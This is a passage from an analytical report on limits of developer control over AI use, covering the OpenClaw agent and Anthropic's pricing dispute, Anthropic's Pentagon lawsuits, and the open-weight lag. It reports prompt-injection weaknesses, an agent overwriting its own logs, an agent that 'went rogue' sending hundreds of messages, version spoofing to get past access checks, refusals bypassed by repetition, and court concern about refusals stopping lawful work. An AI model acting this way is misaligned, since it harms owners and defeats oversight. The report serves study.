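The best-known scaffold of that kind is OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Peter Steinberger built it as a hobby project around Anthropic's Claude models. During 2026 Anthropic repeatedly changed what its subscribers had to pay to run Claude in OpenClaw, and OpenAI hired Steinberger. The dispute tested how far a frontier developer could use its control over model access to influence a scaffold it hadn't written.

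### How OpenClaw works

The owner installs OpenClaw, connects it to a model and sends it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Slack or Telegram. People use it to clear their inboxes, book restaurants and check in for flights. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examined the source code as of March 2026. OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files on the owner's machine, so the owner can read whatever the agent has stored. Another text file, SOUL.md, holds the owner's instructions on how the agent should behave, under the headings "Core Truths", "Boundaries" and "Vibe". OpenClaw adds these instructions to the prompt every time it calls a model. Other people publish add-ons, called skills, in a public registry.

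The owner also picks the model. OpenClaw works with models from many companies, and with open-weight models on the owner's own hardware.

Unlike AutoGPT, which needed somebody to give it a goal and start it, OpenClaw wakes itself every 30 minutes by default and looks for something to do. OpenClaw's current documentation calls this a "proactive check". The agent waits until it is idle, runs the check and sends the result to its owner in a private message. The owner can change the schedule or permanently delete the check. In OpenClaw's earlier documentation, the default was one hour for people who logged in with an Anthropic subscription, perhaps so that they would reach their usage limits more slowly. OpenClaw's developers therefore chose how often many agents would act unprompted, but each owner could overrule them.

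The first version of the code dates from 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026, according to Willison (2026), 600 people had contributed 10,000 changes and the project had 196,000 GitHub stars. AutoGPT still had fewer stars than that in November 2026, more than three years after its release.

### Security warnings and the move to OpenAI

One owner gave OpenClaw access to iMessage and reported that it "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) also reported a more general warning from security experts that the agent can read private data, send messages to the outside world, and read text written by strangers. One researcher called this combination the "lethal trifecta", which leaves an agent especially exposed to prompt injection.

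Ge found several weaknesses that make such an attack easier. The boundaries in SOUL.md depend on how the model interprets them, so a well-written injection can get around them. OpenClaw offered a sandbox but left it off by default. Skill developers declare which permissions their skills need, and nothing checks that the skills stay within them. A compromised agent could also overwrite its own logs. A frontier developer can train its model to resist hidden instructions, but it can't turn on the sandbox for OpenClaw's users.

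Ge also tested a remedy that builders could add without a frontier developer's help, in which a second model compares each proposed action with the original task and blocks it if they don't match. On a test set of 1,081 tool requests, the language models Ge tried as judges, including small ones that run locally, caught 93.0% to 98.5% of the attacks that used hidden instructions or planted data. Malicious skills were harder to catch. The main drawback is false alarms, as with the developers' classifiers. If one request in a hundred were an attack, more than three-quarters of the requests blocked by the best local judge would be harmless.

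Heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions* reported that Chinese authorities had banned AI agents from office computers because they feared the agents' autonomous access to data. Such a ban applies regardless of which company made the model.

On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that Steinberger would work on "the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support. OpenAI already sponsored it, according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*. Steinberger wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and thought this required more work on safety and "access to the very latest models and research". He had built the most popular independent scaffold, and he concluded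 that the next step needed a frontier developer. OpenAI gained Steinberger's work but not exclusive control of OpenClaw, because anyone can copy and change open-source code.

### The dispute over what a subscription covers

Anthropic sells Claude in two main ways. A subscription costs most individuals between $20 and $200 a month and allows use up to certain limits, while the API charges for every token. An agent that works day and night is cheap on a subscription and expensive on the API. Heise's video team ran OpenClaw on Claude Opus through the API and spent $109.55 in one day. Thirty such days would cost about $3,290, or 16 times the price of the $200 plan. Anthropic calculates that Claude Code costs an average of $6 a day per professional developer.

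In January, Anthropic began to block outside programs that ran on subscriptions by identifying themselves to its servers as Claude Code, and it also banned some users by mistake. VentureBeat, which used OpenCode as its main example, reported that Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar told users that outside scaffolds caused bugs the company couldn't diagnose. *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, lists OpenClaw among the tools that stopped working.

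In February, Anthropic changed its documentation to forbid the use of subscription logins in any other product. Engineer's Codex reported that, after an uproar, Anthropic said nothing was changing. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* terms still bar outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or routing requests through their users' individual plans, and Anthropic may enforce this without notice.

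On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering outside tools such as OpenClaw. The change took effect on 4 April, though The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives the date as 5 April. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had tried to dissuade Anthropic but, by Steinberger's account, had won only a week's delay. That delay would explain why Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, was offering replacements for Claude in *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) as early as 27 March.

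Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid by the token, either through the API or as "extra usage" on top of their plan. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, and its *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) confirms that they could spend it in other companies' products. They could also use the prepaid bundles described in Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* in those products, at discounts of up to 30%.

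By 21 April Anthropic had partly relented. According to OpenClaw's documentation, quoted by KOCPC, Anthropic staff had told the project that subscribers could use it again through Claude Code. In this arrangement OpenClaw starts the owner's copy of Claude Code, where the owner has already logged in, and passes the work to it.

On 13 May Anthropic announced that "programmatic" use, meaning scripts, outside tools and Claude Code's non-interactive mode, would have its own monthly credit from 15 June. Most individual subscribers would get between $20 and $200, depending on their plan, and would pay API prices once they had used it up. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) treated the change as a reversal of the April ban with a large catch. The catch was the rate, and The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for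 programmatic use* calculated that the credit would almost certainly buy less usage than subscribers had been getting. Zed (2026), a code editor company whose users were affected, estimated that subscriptions had given agents 15 to 30 times as much use as the same money bought through the API.

In June, Anthropic withdrew the plan on the day it was due to start, about two hours after announcing that it had begun, according to the column on ifeng. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms the pause and adds that outside apps still draw on subscription limits.

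On 7 October, according to the same help page, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Nothing changed for people who log in with a subscription. The credits expire each month, and customers can't spend them in Claude Code or the Claude apps. A subscriber could presumably spend them on OpenClaw by connecting it with an API key.

The table shows how these changes would have affected a subscriber on the $200 plan whose OpenClaw agent used $1,000 worth of tokens a month at API prices. It assumes the plan's limits allowed that much use and ignores discounts.

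| Period in 2026 | How OpenClaw used Claude | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 April | Subscription login | $200 |
| From 4 April | Extra usage, on top of the subscription | $1,200 |
| From about 21 April | Subscription login, through Claude Code | $200 |
| From 15 June, under the withdrawn plan | $200 credit, then API prices | $1,000 |
| Since 15 June | Subscription login, through Claude Code | $200 |

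At least one outside scaffold did not get its old price back. In *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, Junaid (2026) describes trying a coding agent called Pi in the summer. Pi logged in to Claude directly and displayed a warning that Anthropic would charge for each token. The pricing probably differed because OpenClaw's requests now passed through Anthropic's own program.

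### OpenAI's welcome

OpenAI took the opposite approach. In January OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that OpenCode and OpenAI were working together to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions inside OpenCode. When Anthropic ended flat-rate use in April, the OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux hinted that OpenAI would offer it instead. After the May announcement, Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported.

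Generosity may have cost OpenAI less than it would have cost Anthropic. The Decoder thought Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic, because its models were the strongest at the time and Steinberger had built the program around Claude. It doubted that OpenAI could keep its prices if it faced the same demand.

Owners had alternatives besides OpenAI. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the project's guide to using Claude, also directs them to subscriptions from three Chinese suppliers, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. Changing the model takes one short command. Hugging Face recommended either paying for a hosted open-weight model or running one at home. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reported that some users were already exploring local models, which would remove their agents from any developer's view.

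### Anthropic changed the price but not the permissions

Anthropic put the April change into effect in less than a day and canceled the June one in about two hours. Nobody else in the chain could have acted so fast on so many agents. OpenClaw had more than 135,000 installations at the time of the April ban, according to an estimate in the ifeng column. Steinberger couldn't refuse the change, and the owners could only pay more or leave.

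It was a change in billing, however. An owner who paid API prices could run the same agent with the same tools and half-hourly wake-ups, still without a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's guide, even when OpenClaw works through Claude Code, it controls the approvals for Claude Code's tools. Anthropic had put its own program between OpenClaw and the model, but OpenClaw and the owner still set the rules on what the agent could do alone.

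Paying by the token does give owners a reason to wake their agents less often, perhaps once an hour or once a day. Suppose each wake-up sends 50,000 tokens to Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens. Each wake-up then costs 20 cents, and 48 a day cost $288 in a 30-day month, even if the agent never finds anything to do. On a flat subscription, an extra wake-up costs nothing until the owner reaches a limit. But the price doesn't affect what the agent may do once it is awake, and somebody who earns enough from an agent will pay.

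The abandoned May plan came closest to charging for autonomy, because it separated "interactive" from "programmatic" use. But the distinction depended on which software sent the request, and only loosely on whether anyone was supervising. A programmer who ran Claude Code through Zed's own connection and checked every step would have paid the programmatic rate, while someone who started it in an ordinary terminal and left it to work for hours would have stayed on the subscription. Zed advised its users to avoid the new rate by running Claude Code in a terminal inside the editor.

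Recognising the software is difficult. The January block targeted programs that posed as Claude Code. OpenClaw's guide describes a way to connect with a subscription token in which OpenClaw reports a Claude Code version number to Anthropic. If Anthropic rejects the version as too old, OpenClaw retries with the number given in the rejection. Anthropic could probably find other signs that a request comes from an outside program.

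### Saving computing power or protecting Claude Code

Anthropic's stated reason in April was capacity. Cherny wrote that its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Part of the explanation was that Anthropic had built Claude Code to use prompt caching well, whereas tools like OpenClaw often didn't. Prompt caching stores text that Anthropic has already processed, which makes it much cheaper for an agent to resend its conversation at every turn. Sending the same 50,000 tokens 20 times in quick succession costs $4 at Opus 5.5's full price. With caching, the first copy costs 25 cents and the other 19 copies cost a total of 19 cents.

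Steinberger suspected another motive, accusing Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its closed product and then shutting out the open-source original. "Funny how timings match up," Steinberger wrote. Steinberger was not a neutral observer, since by then he worked for Anthropic's main rival, and Anthropic's lawyers had earlier forced him to rename the project because its first name sounded too much like Claude.

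Anthropic's earlier conduct lends the accusation some support. In June 2025 it cut off nearly all the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. It withdrew OpenAI's access that August, and staff at Elon Musk's xAI lost theirs in January 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product. OpenClaw's users, by contrast, could always buy the same models through the API. Cherny also contributed code that helped OpenClaw use the cache better, which would be odd if Anthropic wanted to destroy the product.

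Cost can't fully explain why Anthropic treated outside tools differently, because Claude Code users were expensive too. VentureBeat quoted a user's estimate that a month of Claude Code could easily consume more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, when the most expensive individual plan cost $200. If Anthropic had cared only about computing power, it could have tightened the limits for every subscriber, whatever software they used. It did introduce stricter limits at busy times, but it also tried to end the discount for outside tools, while its May plan would have left interactive use of Claude Code unchanged. Better caching justifies some difference in treatment. The rest looks like an ordinary business decision to subsidise its own product and charge competitors' customers the full price.

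Neither motive has much to do with how freely agents act. Cherny didn't cite the runaway messages, the missing sandbox or the half-hourly wake-ups, and Anthropic was loosening the controls in its own agent. Until August, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. That month, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that Anthropic had changed the default to "auto mode", which spares users most of those requests.

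## Anthropic, the Pentagon and a usage policy against autonomous weapons

In August 2026, the same month Anthropic cut back approvals in Claude Code, it was in court over a limit on autonomy that it had refused to give up. Its contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

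### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no person involved. Anthropic did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and Amodei accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. But he considered today's frontier models too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the models.

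This limits autonomy in the strict sense. Claude could help an officer choose a target, but it could not choose one for a weapon that would fire without an officer's decision. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Anthropic refused to let the military be only an observer.

The limit on surveillance concerns purpose more than autonomy, and it shows why Anthropic would not accept the word "lawful". Amodei noted that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable model could automatically combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, for millions of people. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, the law has not caught up with AI, so a contract for every lawful use would permit it.

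### From a contract clause to a security label

According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its two lawsuits, the Pentagon accepted both limits when it began using Claude models built for government. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement in 2025 worth up to $200 million. It first asked for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic offered to loosen its other restrictions but kept these two.

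In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a "supply chain risk" or take over Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. Amodei noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

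The label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. One version comes from a 2018 law that Congress passed with companies such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei in mind. Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which the government had publicly used that version.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the label and declared that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, but also required the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. The two sides kept negotiating, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the label later that day. On 6 March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products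 within 180 days.

### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Label under the 2018 supply chain law | Label under a law specific to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Federal district court in San Francisco |
| Early ruling | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April | Suspended the label, 26 March |
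| Main ruling | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September | For Anthropic, 27 August |
| Next step | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, 13 October | Government may appeal |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Lin also rejected the security rationale, finding that Anthropic had no hidden access to models on military systems and that Claude was "no riskier to the national security" than any other opaque AI model. Lin noted that officials were still discussing working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. Anthropic had similarly argued that a saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms.

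Lin's ruling also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, as well as orders by eight civilian agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means.

The Washington court took nearly the opposite view of the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI. They were worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, 2026,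 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

The rulings are compatible because they concern different labels. The surviving label bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, but the contractors can use it for other customers.

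In its request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argued that the majority's reading "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

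### Whether Anthropic could enforce its own rule

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" over the military. Anthropic said it had less control over the military's use of Claude than over an ordinary business customer's. The military ran Claude on classified systems through a partner's platform, so Anthropic could not see or filter requests, or switch the model off. Government staff also tested each version before using it. Anthropic told the court that its usage policy was "just a contractual limitation".

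Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had put the two limits in its contracts and in safeguards built into its models. The accounts may be compatible, because trained refusals stay with a model wherever it runs. The refusals that worried the Washington court may therefore not have involved any action by Anthropic at the time.

Training is a poor way to enforce this rule, however, because a request to pick out enemy vehicles in drone footage looks the same whether the answer goes to an officer or a missile. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its promise that a person would decide.

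### What rival developers signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the label. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. It also describes three red lines, which The Decoder lists as domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions.

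OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected but kept more technical control. It agreed to serve the military only from the cloud, with its own safety systems and classifiers running, and not to put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. This is an obstacle to autonomous weapons that must work when an enemy jams their signals, because they can't depend on a distant server. But a drone with a working connection could still send pictures to the cloud and act on the reply. OpenAI's classifiers would then have the usual difficulty telling whether an officer had reviewed the reply first.

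OpenAI maintained that its contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that it probably doesn't. If they are right, a change in the law could loosen the contract's limit on such weapons without OpenAI's consent.

On 1 May, nine weeks after the label, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The eight were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In July, the Office of Senator Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in these contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether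 Google or SpaceX secured limits like OpenAI's.

Google and OpenAI signed even though some of their staff wanted such limits. More than 100 Google workers had asked for them in February, and employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Claude. Michael said in June that the switch to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, was about two-thirds complete and had caused little disruption. This is the Pentagon's own estimate, and its continued interest in Mythos suggests it did not consider the substitutes as good for every purpose. For most of its work, though, Anthropic's refusal changed which company supplied the model.

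Anthropic also lost business by refusing, and it says the label cost it billions of dollars. The earlier calculation about developers holding back allowed for a small chance that a single pressure would make them all give way. A government that wants the same clause in every AI contract can apply that pressure deliberately. Developers that saw how Anthropic was treated now have more reason to accept the clause.

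### Running a model with no supplier to ask

A government could avoid the negotiation by downloading an open-weight model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that these models give governments the most control, because no supplier can withdraw them or change the terms. OpenAI itself released a pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 under a licence that permits military use. The Pentagon could run them on its own classified machines without agreeing to OpenAI's three red lines or sending requests through OpenAI's classifiers.

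Open weights would give the military only a limited advantage over Claude, since Anthropic already had no access to the copies on classified systems. The military would gain the legal right to use the model as it likes and the ability to train away refusals, which is probably more useful than the legal right. It would also keep the model if the supplier lost interest or went bankrupt. But it would lose the help of the supplier's engineers, and would have to update the model itself or wait for the next release.

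It would also be using a weaker model. gpt-oss was more than a year old when the appeals court ruled, and open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months. This strengthens Amodei's objection to weapons that choose their own targets, because a less capable model will probably make more mistakes about whom to attack. A government might accept those mistakes, but no contract would have made the weapon safer.

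Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on surveillance is easier to get around with a downloaded model. Sorting purchased location records and linking them to names is mostly routine work repeated an enormous number of times, and a mistake about one person doesn't stop the work on the others. An ordinary open-weight model could do much of it, given enough computing power.

The Pentagon seems to have treated open-weight models as a fallback. Michael named OpenAI's and Google's models as replacements, though one of the eight signatories, Reflection, is a start-up that makes open models. Even an unused fallback helps the buyer, because a developer has less leverage over a government that could run a model itself. The option would have mattered much more if every leading developer had refused.

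A developer can keep its own model out of a weapon if the government lets it refuse. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove even that choice. Whether somebody builds the weapon anyway depends on the other suppliers, the quality of the models anyone can download, and what the government wants.

### Who should decide

The main argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic authority. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more practical argument, contending that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. The Washington court noted a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract barred Claude from a military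 operation already under way. Amodei had said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations, but even a flat prohibition has to be interpreted, and it is hard to settle a dispute over its meaning during an operation.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. On this view, a company that knows how its product fails may decline to sell it for a job where failure kills people, and a customer who disagrees may buy elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the move.

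Both sides agree that the Pentagon is free to reject Anthropic's terms and that Anthropic may lose the contract. They disagree about whether insisting on such terms makes a company a security risk. If it does, any developer that keeps a limit on autonomy risks losing sales for contractors' military work as well as its own military contracts.

The Pentagon has also denied wanting either use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, a law against both would restrict it little. Congress could pass one and leave the phrase "any lawful use" in the contracts, since they would no longer cover what the law forbids. The law would apply whether the Pentagon used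 Claude, a rival's model or a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. Congress would still need to know what the military does with these models, and Warren's office complained in July that the Pentagon had not told it.

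## Open-weight models and how long control over API access lasts

Premise 4 is that no good substitute for the frontier developers' models exists outside their control. Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt it, because a government that dislikes a developer's contract can download one and run it without a contract, and so can a shop, a hobbyist or a criminal. But open-weight models usually appear some months after closed models of equal capability, and during those months the developers' control over access still has some effect.

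### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor requests, run classifiers, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone bypasses it, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer permanently loses all these options when it releases the weights.

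An open-weight model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can train them away. Often they don't need to. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's refusals did nearly all the blocking, so an open-weight release lets users remove the most effective safeguard.

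A company also can't undo the release of a model's weights. Anthropic changed what Claude Code would do for every user by adding two sentences on its own servers. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, can't do the same to a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that somebody downloaded in November. It could take the file off its website, but other people would still have copies to share. A closed developer has to decide to hold back again for every new model and every new customer, but one company's decision to publish is enough to end developers' control over that level of capability.

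### Hosting companies

The strongest open models are too big for most people to run themselves. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than any single graphics processor holds. Many users therefore pay a hosting company to run an open model for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested two Chinese models this way, Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and GLM-4.7 through Together. AISI also used outside hosts for the open models it tested.

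A company that hosts an open-weight model has most of the powers that a closed developer has over customers, but its customers can leave much more easily. A customer who switches from Claude to GPT has to check that the agent still works, while one who switches hosts can keep the same model. Hosts of the same model compete mostly on price, speed and convenience, so each has a reason not to demand proof of human approval if the others don't.

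| Control | Closed model through an API | Open model at a hosting company | Open model on the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and filtering requests | Developer | Host | Owner |
| Closing an account | Developer, which ends access to the model | Host, but others offer the same model | No account to close |
| Removing trained refusals | Developer | Anyone, if a host will run the altered model | Owner |
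| Withdrawing the model | Developer | Each host, for its own customers | Nobody |

The last column applies to smaller models sooner than to large ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics processor match frontier performance within a year. A person who wants an agent that no company can see may have to accept a model up to a year behind the frontier.

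### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take the best open model on a given day and find when a closed model first did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

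Open models' lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a figure from release day understates how far behind they usually are. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out this summer. If no other open model overtook it, its lag would have passed six months by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it. If new open models arrive *L* months behind and *T* months apart, the average lag is *L* + *T*/2. For example, models that arrive two months behind and four months apart are four months behind on average.

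Epoch AI avoids the problem by averaging the gap over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model on an index combining many benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three in its October 2025 estimate.

The size of the gap depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient toward open models. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average gap would be six months.

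The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because open developers train harder towards the public tests, which Epoch gives as one reason its own figure may be too low.

Estimates of how the gap is changing are even less reliable than estimates of its size. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap on the main Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended that trend and projected that the gap would close on that date. Dborin didn't believe the projection, because the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had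 stayed flat at just under five months. When the date came, Raschka measured a gap of three months.

### Hacking and other long tasks

A general index mixes short questions with long jobs. The long jobs matter more for an agent that works unsupervised, and testers have measured them most carefully in hacking.

In July, AISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June. The first was 70 short tasks, from novice exercises to problems that need deep expertise, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert some 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six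 to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

The larger gap on the longer attack is consistent with open models falling further behind as tasks get longer. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks for testing long attacks than it has short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

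CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the best open one at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In May, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a longer gap than AISI measured two months later.

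AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models could repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Open models seem to have done so in about half a year. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier as of October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 crossed Mythos Preview's threshold. If so, an ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders in April was available by autumn to anyone with enough hardware.

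The usual measure for software work is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. In an early comparison, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to newer METR data and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

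| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average over days | 4, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking: short tasks, then a long attack | 4, then nearly 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of software task | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, on one day | 3 |

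### From a lag to a window of control

The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long developers can keep a given ability to themselves and their customers. If the length of task a closed model can complete doubles every *D* months, the longest tasks an open-weight model *L* months behind can complete are shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

In Mozilla's fit, the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so if open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models have a task length 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. If the best closed model has a task length of 12 hours, the best open model has one of about seven hours.

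That doubling time is uncertain. METR (2026) put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but progress has since sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. The table therefore also includes a four-month doubling time.

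| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka's general index) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 months (Epoch's general index) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 7 months (upper end for hacking) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 12 months (consumer hardware) | 3.3 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

Faster progress increases the ratio between the task lengths that closed and open models can handle, but it doesn't give anybody more time before open models catch up. If task lengths double every four months and open models are four months behind, closed models can do tasks twice as long. A developer that refuses to let its model do a particular task still delays that task by only four months.

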